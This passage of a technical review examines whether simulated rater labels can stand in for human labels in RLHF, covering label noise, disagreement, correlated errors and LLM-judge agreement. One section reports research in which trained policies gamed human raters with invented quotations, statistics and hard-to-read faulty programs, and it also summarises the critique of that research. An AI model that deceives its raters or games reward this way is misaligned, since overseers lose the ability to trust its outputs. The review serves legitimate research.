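which rearranges to q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Slips shrink the margin over an even split by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Near an even choice, the standard error after n labels is about 1/(2√n) with or without slips, so detecting the smaller margin equally well takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. A flip rate of 10% costs a factor of 1.6, 25% costs a factor of 4, and 40% costs a factor of 25.

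The next table gives the number of labels at which the margin equals two standard errors when the flip rate is 25%.

| Chance of picking A without slips | Labels, no slips | Labels, 25% flips | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 396 | 1,596 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 96 | 396 | 4.1 |
| 70% | 21 | 96 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 7 | 40 | 5.7 |

Clear pairs still need far fewer labels than close ones, but slips multiply their cost by more.

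*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects the DPO loss for labels flipped at random with probability ε. It proves that the trained policy's error is at most of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n), where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of labels. Keeping this bound at its value without flips again requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes that the learner knows ε and that ε is the same for every pair.

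*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one of the few direct measurements of how consistently people choose. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and chose against it with probability ε, independently each time, the agreement rate A would be 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) and the label multiplier would be 1/(2A − 1). Under that assumption, 68% agreement implies a flip rate ε of 20% and a multiplier of 2.8. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone gives the multiplier a range of about 1.7 to 7.

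The same 68% agreement could also arise without slips. A person who picks A with probability 0.8 each time will make the same choice twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats. A simulator that samples its labels already has this kind of inconsistency, so adding a 20% flip rate would count the same noise twice. Slips differ in that they also affect clear pairs. In the repeated comparisons, participants were least consistent on choices they had marked "slightly better", which suggests that close calls explain much of the inconsistency.

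Some simulators now also make errors more often on close pairs, as people do. Metz and colleagues add noise to the rewards before comparing them, so that mostly near-ties flip, and contrast this with the uniform 10% error rate that Christiano's team used. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also flips close pairs more often than clear ones. Both designs are more plausible than uniform flips, but neither takes its noise level from human raters.

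Prompted language models are inconsistent too, so replacing people with one changes the pattern of noise but does not remove it. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

### Ties, order, fatigue and drift

People comparing two options often see no difference worth reporting. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared how people and two model judges rated pairs of research ideas, with ties allowed.

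| Raters compared | Same answer | No direct contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Two model judges | 82.0% | 93.3% |

Two people rarely preferred opposite ideas. When they disagreed, usually one preferred an idea and the other saw a tie. If the interface forces a choice, people will pick at random in many of those ties.

Researchers who allow ties or "can't tell" answers often discard them, so a label count depends on whether it includes the discarded answers. If 10% of answers are unusable for random pairs and 50% are unusable for a selective method's pairs, random selection requires about 1.1 answers per usable label and the selective method requires 2. A tenfold saving in usable labels would then be a 5.6-fold saving in answers paid for. Simulators can hide this difference. For example, Metz's team drops pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard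 deviation, so their simulated rater never labels the hardest pairs.

The order of responses can't affect a reward model that scores each one separately, but it can affect a prompted judge. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reversed the order of the ideas and found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent verdicts on significance and clarity only 72% to 76% of the time. There is less evidence about people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then later rated some pairs again in the reverse order. They repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. But they were rating similarity rather than choosing between responses, and the delay could have caused the changes as easily as the order.

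Randomizing the order of the responses turns a rater's bias toward the first one into ordinary noise. If a rater picks the first response regardless of content 10% of the time, half of those picks will be right by luck, so the flip rate is 5% and the experiment needs 1.2 times as many labels. But if one method's responses always come first, the bias favors that method no matter how many labels the experimenter collects.

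Fatigue and changing standards are the least measured of these effects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both as sources of error in preference data but gives no rates. The three-day repeat test would count a changed standard as inconsistency, so it can't distinguish changed standards from mistakes. Changing standards could also make a method that needs few labels look better with people than in simulation, because collecting ten times as many labels for a baseline may take much longer. By the end, the baseline's oldest labels may reflect standards that the raters no longer hold.

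### What the rater is judging

When the task has many steps, simulators usually add up the reward in each clip and prefer the clip with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

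value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position)

where a position's value is the most reward the agent could still collect from there. Suppose each step costs one point, and two clips show a vehicle taking two steps, one toward its goal and one away from it. Both clips collect −2, so the usual rule predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is 0. The regret of the second is 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them, and the logistic formula gives a 98% preference for the first.

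To see which rule fits people better, the team taught participants the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. They measured each rule's average loss on held-out choices, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Regret fit better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward, but even 0.57 corresponds to giving people's answers a probability of only about 57%. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because a "no preference" answer always has a loss of at least 0.69.

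The assumed rule also changed how many labels the learner needed. With training sets of about 18 to 91 human choices, the learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than the other learner. With 181 or more choices, both learners always found one.

In some tasks, no number of labels can make up for a simulator that chooses by the wrong rule. Imagine a gamble with even odds of winning 11 points or losing 10, next to a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. If a deterministic simulator compares the rewards collected, it ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Its labels are the same for both prizes, so we can't tell from them whether the agent should gamble.

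What people are shown and taught can change which rule they follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught everyone the same rewards, then showed some participants each clip's total reward and others its regret. Each group's choices moved toward the rule based on the number it saw. Training people to apply a rule also worked, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. When people trained on the delivery game were tested on a different game, the regret training no longer had an effect. The team suspects that the mental effort tired participants, but didn't measure fatigue.

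The two rules largely coincide in most chatbot training, which treats a whole response as a single step. The difference matters for robots, games and agents that act over many turns. Hatgis-Kessell's team also found that people with the same goal can give different labels when the question or the information on screen changes, and this still applies to chatbots.

### Raters who want different things

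So far, each rater has had one underlying preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement between raters in two datasets where several people judged each pair. It set aside pairs on which raters expressed only ties or slight preferences. Raters still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which one rater might notice and another miss, contributed to only 14% and 24%. So most of these disputes came from taste or different readings of the prompt, and more careful raters wouldn't have removed them.

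Such disputes barely show in a standard reward model's probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. One 27-billion-parameter model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on agreed pairs and 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. A gold reward model with this fault would produce confident, consistent labels on pairs where people split. Sampling labels from its probabilities wouldn't fix this, because the probabilities themselves are too extreme.

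Pooling labels from groups that disagree has the same effect on the average as random labeling errors. Suppose 60% of raters pick A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% pick B with probability 0.9. The chance that a random rater picks A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. It would also be 0.58 if every rater picked A with probability 0.9 and a random 40% of the labels were then flipped. In either case, it takes about 150 labels to put A's expected share two standard errors above 50%.

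More labels help the learner recover what everyone wants when the errors are random slips, but with opposed groups they only give a more precise estimate of an average that matches nobody's preferences. In this example, the Bradley–Terry reward difference converges to 0.32, while the true difference is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. A policy that maximizes this reward gives everyone A. If the groups were equal in size, the difference would converge to zero, as it would if nobody had a preference.

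Collecting more pairwise labels doesn't necessarily reveal the groups, either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences among hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead kept every rater's label and trained reward models to predict a range of rewards for each response. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

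With three groups, the average may not form a ranking. If equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports related inconsistencies in language models. Every model in the study showed statistically significant violations of the ordering that Bradley–Terry requires, on every dataset. A gold reward model can't produce these violations, because it gives each response a single score.

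Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training on pairwise comparisons finds the closest fit that a single reward allows. They also generated two sets of artificial labels, one that followed the Bradley–Terry rule and one that broke it, and measured the average error in the learned preference probabilities.

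| Labels | Error when the rule holds | Error when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Using a thousand times more labels removed over half the error in the first case and about a third in the second. If human labels don't follow the rule, a method that easily reaches a performance level in simulation may be unable to reach it with human labels, and a label-efficiency ratio at that level would be meaningless.

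### When noise cancels in a ratio

A simulator can be far more consistent than people and still give the right label-efficiency ratio, because noise that costs two methods the same factor cancels when one label count is divided by the other. If ε is the flip rate on method X's pairs and ε₀ the rate on the baseline's pairs, and most of the choices are close, then

ratio with noise = ratio without noise × ((1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε₀))²

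The table starts from a tenfold advantage and holds the baseline's flip rate at 20%.

| Flip rate on X's pairs | X's advantage with noisy labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17.8x |
| 20% | 10x |
| 25% | 6.9x |
| 30% | 4.4x |
| 35% | 2.5x |
| 40% | 1.1x |

These flip rates are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured separately how consistently people label the pairs a selective method would choose and the pairs a random one would. But the table shows that the selective method's advantage depends heavily on these rates. Switching from a simulator to people could help a method that happens to select clear contrasts, while a method that selects pairs people find hard could lose nearly all its advantage.

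Pukdee's team found a related effect in an artificial task with 16 items. They chose comparisons to link the items better, then varied the size of the reward differences, which under the Bradley–Terry rule also determines how consistent the labels are. Choosing comparisons this way improved accuracy when the differences were large but not when they were small. If a simulator's reward differences are larger than people's, it may exaggerate the benefit of choosing pairs well.

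### An uncertain learner and an undecided person

Whether an exploring algorithm selects pairs that people find hard depends on how it defines an informative pair. If its training data contains nothing similar to a pair, the algorithm can be uncertain about that pair even when every person would agree on it, and it can learn much from another label. It learns little from another label when it is already certain that people are evenly split.

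Some selection rules don't make this distinction. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos score each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, so a predicted even split always counts as most informative. With an ensemble of reward models, this score divides into two parts:

score of the average prediction = average of p(1 − p) across the ensemble + variance of p across the ensemble

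The first part estimates how inconsistent people's answers will be, and the second measures how much the learner still has to learn. When half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the second part is 0.16 of the 0.25 score. When all the models predict 0.5, the score is still 0.25, but the second part is zero. Variance-seeking selection, the rule behind the thousandfold projection, uses only the second part, so it avoids the most obvious mistake.

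Scoring pairs by the variance in p still favors close pairs, because the logistic curve is steepest at p = 50%. When uncertainty about the reward difference is small, the variance in p is roughly (p(1 − p))² times the variance of that difference. A pair near 50% therefore scores almost eight times as high as a pair near 90% with the same uncertainty about rewards. The learner may be uncertain about a pair when people aren't, but this rule will tend to select pairs that people are undecided about.

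B-Pref provides a test of whether that tendency cancels the benefit. On the four-legged walking task, with a teacher that answered "equal" when rewards were close, uncertainty-based selection drew more "equal" answers and fewer labels that named a winner than the other selection rules, but it still led to the best performance. So close pairs are not necessarily wasted. But B-Pref's teacher reported each tie accurately, and an "equal" answer shows the learner that two rewards are similar. A person who must choose a winner picks at random instead, and the learner needs many such labels to recognize the tie.

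## Is a reward model easier to learn from than a person?

A person who never made a labeling mistake could still be harder to learn from than a reward model. A proxy reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps many of the tendencies it learned in pretraining. A gold reward model starts the same way, often from similar text, so the two may share many preferences before the proxy is trained on any labels. If that makes the gold model's preferences easier to learn, simulated experiments will understate how many human labels a method needs.

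Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training identical proxies on a gold reward model's labels and on human labels for the same pairs, then comparing how many labels each needs. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of what reward models inherit and how similar different models' mistakes are.

### What a proxy knows before the first label

The size of a gold model doesn't by itself determine how many labels a learner needs. If a learner fits a reward as a weighted sum of d features of each response, its error after n labels is typically proportional to √(d/n), so the number of labels needed for a given error is proportional to d. If 100 of the learner's features are enough to express the gold reward but people's reward takes 400, people's preferences take four times as many labels to learn, whether the gold model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion.

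A factor of four that applied to every method would cancel in a label-efficiency ratio, but methods that explore might lose more than others. The 100 reward heads that Asghari and colleagues used all share one internal representation. If that representation leaves out something people care about, the heads can all give the same wrong answer, and the algorithm then has no basis for requesting a label.

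In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show how long inherited preferences can last. They used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom.

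The team then trained its own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets reduced the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

By comparison, the tenfold saving that Asghari's team measured involved fewer than 20,000 labels. If a learner already leans the same way as the simulator on some question, it needs no labels to match the simulator there. If people lean the other way, the learner must first unlearn its own preference, and 20,000 labels may not be enough. The Gemini simulator and the Gemma policies both come from Google, but Christian's team didn't test whether the two families share leanings. Their experiments also used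 small models, one-word answers and only two dimensions of value, so the figure of 100,000 is a reason for caution about small label counts, not an estimate of what ordinary chatbot training needs.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies.

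People share mistakes too, though less often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

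independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Across three datasets, the figure ranged from 2.2 to 2.5 for the models and from 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels.

Models' errors are more highly correlated in forecasting, but those correlations deserve less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. A forecasting error is the gap between a prediction and what happened, so a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

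The most relevant measurements use preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six leading commercial models and five open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models.

| Judges compared | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
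| Two small open models | 0.20 |
| A leading model and a small open model | 0.07 |

In this test, two leading models from different companies were as alike as two versions of Gemini, so choosing a second simulator from another company does little to make its errors independent of the first's.

### Is a much larger simulator hard enough to copy?

The last row of that table supports the usual defense of simulated experiments, that a gold model much larger than the proxy is too complex for the proxy to copy. Coste and colleagues also give this defense, which would fail if small models made the same mistakes as large ones. Hossain's team found almost no correlation between the two sets of mistakes. Their small models included a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and their large ones included three Gemini models, so the pairing resembles the one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

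Differences in accuracy explain part of the low correlation. The small judges were right 66% of the time and the leading ones 89%, and two judges with such different error rates can't have a correlation above about 0.49. The measured 0.07 is still far below that limit. A bigger reservation is that the small models judged without any training on the large models' labels. A proxy does get that training, and the correlation beforehand doesn't show how quickly the proxy learns to match their judgments.

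A learner can also reach a high win rate without fully copying the simulator. If most of the possible improvement comes from simple things, such as following the instruction and finishing the answer, the learner picks those up early, and the simulator's more complex preferences hardly affect how many labels it needs. People's preferences might depend mostly on the same simple things, or they might depend on something that is difficult for a language model, such as whether a claim is true.

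Gold labels do seem hard for proxies to fit perfectly. In Coste's experiments, proxies with at most 1.3 billion parameters matched 60% to 75% of the test labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained proxies with 0.2 to 3 billion parameters on human labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, and these matched 66% to 71%. The similar figures don't suggest that gold labels are easier to fit than human ones, but the comparison is too rough to settle the question because the tasks differ and Coste's team deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs.

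### A simulator that misses a fifth of the reward

A simple calculation shows when a gap between the simulator and people is harmless. Suppose the reward people give a response is the sum of S, which the simulator captures perfectly, and M, which it misses. Over the starting policy's responses, the total reward has mean 0 and variance 1, with 0.8 of the variance coming from S and 0.2 from M.

First suppose that M is independent of S and of everything else the policy changes. Best-of-100 then picks a response that averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in S. One standard deviation of S is √0.8, or 0.89, standard deviations of people's reward, so people's reward rises by an average of 2.24 standard deviations. That is 89% of the 2.51 an experimenter would predict by treating the simulator's reward as the whole of people's reward.

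The 89% applies to every method. If method X reaches some simulated gain with 20,000 labels and method Y needs 200,000, people see 89% of that gain from both, and X keeps its tenfold advantage. If people also gave the labels, M would change some of their choices in ways the learner couldn't predict, and would affect the ratio as the random errors in the last section do.

Now suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is a confident fabrication. The simulator gives these responses a reward of 4, but people give them −1, so their M is −5. All other responses are as before.

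| Draws in best-of-n | Chance of picking a fabrication | Simulator's average reward | People's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.41 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.60 | 0.43 |

The simulator ranks 1,000 draws first, but people rank them last. The ranking of two training methods could reverse in the same way if one optimizes harder than the other.

Checking the simulator on ordinary responses beforehand would barely reveal the problem. The fabrications raise the share of variance that the simulator misses only from 20% to about 22%, and the correlation between S and M is −0.05.

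Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this result. Take a policy that perfectly optimizes a reward r with a KL penalty of strength λ. Its average gain in any other reward m is

gain in m = Cov(m, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. If m is the part the simulator misses and is independent of r, the covariance is zero and optimization leaves m alone. If not, the exponential gives most of the weight to the responses with the highest r, especially when the penalty is weak. A very small group of responses can then determine what happens to m, so a low correlation over ordinary responses isn't enough. The missed part must also be unrelated to r among the responses that the simulator likes best.

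### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

One possible protection is to train several proxies and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste's team trained five proxies from the same language model on the same gold labels, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the rewards: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

The two cautious rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples. With a 44-million-parameter proxy, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which also limited how much the policy improved.

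The gold model produced all of those scores, so the experiment shows that an ensemble can correct errors its members don't share, but not how it handles errors they share with the gold model.

Eisenstein's team used human preference labels and built more varied ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each one for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two that came from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

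This variety helped. For Reddit summaries, the table shows win rates over the starting policy with best-of-64, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward model used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same starting model | 87.3% |
| Five models with different starting models | 90.0% |

Even the varied ensembles missed some problems. When the team trained policies for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, although only about 8% of the responses in the human preference data used that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble rewarded the change, so disagreement among them could not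 reveal the problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the line between good and bad responses, but not when responses are far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that epistemic neural networks, the kind *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses to estimate uncertainty, may have this weakness too. The heads of that paper's network have more in common than Eisenstein's separately trained models did.

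One of the study's judges, a larger reward model, was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The same policies showed more overoptimization when judged by the other, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data. This supports the worry that a judge closely related to the proxies understates overoptimization. Neither judge was human, so the study doesn't show how much overoptimization both missed.

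In later theory, too, ensembles help only to the extent that their members' errors differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the gold reward. Adding members does not remove an error that they share.

Averaging rewards removes less error when the reward models share errors. If the errors of n rewards have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.4, about what Hossain's team found between leading models, averaging five models removes 48% of the variance, and averaging an unlimited number would remove only 60%.

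### When people are fooled too

A policy can also learn to exploit human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the policy read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with a three-minute limit, and 10 students to judge the programs, with a ten-minute limit.

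For the questions, Wen's team trained policies against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
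|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The policies had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote.

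The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people, while true correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. By that measure the reward was a good stand-in for a person, and it passed on a person's weaknesses to the policies trained on it. When the team trained policies on true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

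The results on the questions are less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut each story off so early that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little except the policy's persuasiveness.

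When the critics gave both models the full stories, used a newer policy and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with the general reward model. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. The critics also found that about a third of the programming problems were missing part of their text. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, the task-specific reward model or the human study.

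Wen's team defended the design in a reply that appears with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for question answering. It doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained policies. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the danger depends on whether the labeler can check what the policy writes. A gold reward model without access to the facts has the same limitation as the reward models in Wen's experiment.

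*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence of a similar effect in two openly documented models. After preference training, the models' explanations for wrong answers made the errors harder to spot. For one model's grade-school math answers, raters who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of a set of deceptive errors before preference training and 60.2% after. The raters in this part of the study were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would have missed the same errors.

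In a smaller part of the study with human raters, nineteen students judged whether answers to competition-level math problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. For model raters that gave a verdict at once, the explanation raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. With a sample this small, the students' slight decline could be chance, but they clearly didn't get the large benefit that the models did. An experimenter who used those model raters to decide whether explanations help people check answers would have reached the wrong conclusion.

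## Does high agreement between model judges and people justify the substitution?

Researchers who replace human raters with a model judge usually justify the choice by citing how often the judge agrees with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported an early and influential measurement of this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

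That result supports using GPT-4 to predict a single vote. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would estimate a method's win rate correctly, because an agreement rate measures how often a judge errs without showing which method the errors favor.

### Two judges with 80% agreement

Suppose people compare methods A and B on 100 prompts and prefer each method on 50. Two model judges each agree with people on 80 of the prompts. The first judge's errors favor A and B equally often, while the second judge's errors all favor A.

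| | Even errors | Errors toward A |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A, judge picks A | 40 | 50 |
| People pick A, judge picks B | 10 | 0 |
| People pick B, judge picks A | 10 | 20 |
| People pick B, judge picks B | 40 | 30 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
| Reported win rate for A | 50% | 70% |

The first judge's results correctly show a tie, but the second's show a 70% win rate for A, which most readers would take as a clear victory.

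The error in A's win rate is the share of verdicts wrongly given to A minus the share wrongly given to B. An agreement rate determines only the sum of those two shares, so if people split evenly and the model judge agrees with them 80% of the time, the reported win rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Anyone who has calculated an agreement rate can easily check the direction of the errors, because they already have the data.

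### What the usual statistics measure

Two raters who choose at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, people pick A half the time, so chance agreement with the first judge is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. For the second judge, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is also 50%, so kappa is again 0.60. Correlation doesn't reveal the bias either, since it is 0.60 for the first, even-handed judge and 0.65 for the second, biased one.

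Kappa differs most from the raw percentage when one answer is much more common than the other. If people and a judge each pick A on 90 of 100 pairs, chance agreement is 82%, so actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of −0.11. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked AI-written analyses of human rights cases. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the legal argument was present, but kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present and chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. The low kappa reflects uniform material more than careless rating.

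Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it is unaffected by a constant difference between them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a 0-to-1 scale. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45. This harshness would distort a claim about absolute quality but would not change a ranking of policies.

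### A fair human baseline

Many studies compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, but they often measure the two against different references. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts' ratings, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. This comparison exaggerates the judge's advantage, because an average of 16 ratings contains much less noise than a single rating and is therefore easier to match. If all the experts are equally noisy, one expert should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still higher than that, but by a smaller margin.

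In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison for three software tasks: rating code summaries, the notes programmers attach to code changes, and the readability of code. They held out each person in turn and measured how well that person matched the median of the others. On all three tasks, the best model judge from the original study fell below this human baseline. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, brought no consistent improvement.

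GPT-4 models sometimes appeared to beat human raters on the items that people disputed most. He et al. show that the way researchers select these items can create such an advantage. If an item counts as disputed because certain raters disagreed about it, those raters will necessarily look inconsistent on it, and anyone who had no part in the selection will look better. When the team replaced the model judge with a person left out of the selection for code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

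*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a pass-or-fail test. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The experimenter leaves out each person in turn and counts how often the judge is at least as close to the remaining raters as that person is, and how often the reverse holds. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human work. With an allowance of 0.1, for example, a judge with a share of 75% could beat a person with 80%, given enough items. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of the six models passed.

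The original test requires everyone on a panel to rate the same items, which is rare in large labeling projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by drawing a few human ratings for each item, swapping one for the judge's, and testing whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items are often enough.

These tests measure whether a judge can replace one more rater on individual items. A judge whose errors all favor method A could still pass if individual people make about as many errors, with some favoring each method.

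### Which tasks produce high agreement

Model judges match people best when the task has an answer that a rater can check. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 models and three experts scored 1,994 answers, with the correct answer provided for each. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models roughly matched or slightly exceeded that. Nine other models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score but fell short on kappa.

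Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, asked model judges to decide whether a chatbot had complied with or refused a request to help with research misconduct. On 1,000 responses, kappa between a model judge and a person ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between two people. The case for using a model judge is strong for a task like this.

Model judges agree less with people when the criterion is more subjective, even if nothing else changes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the same five model judges with the same three people on one set of answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

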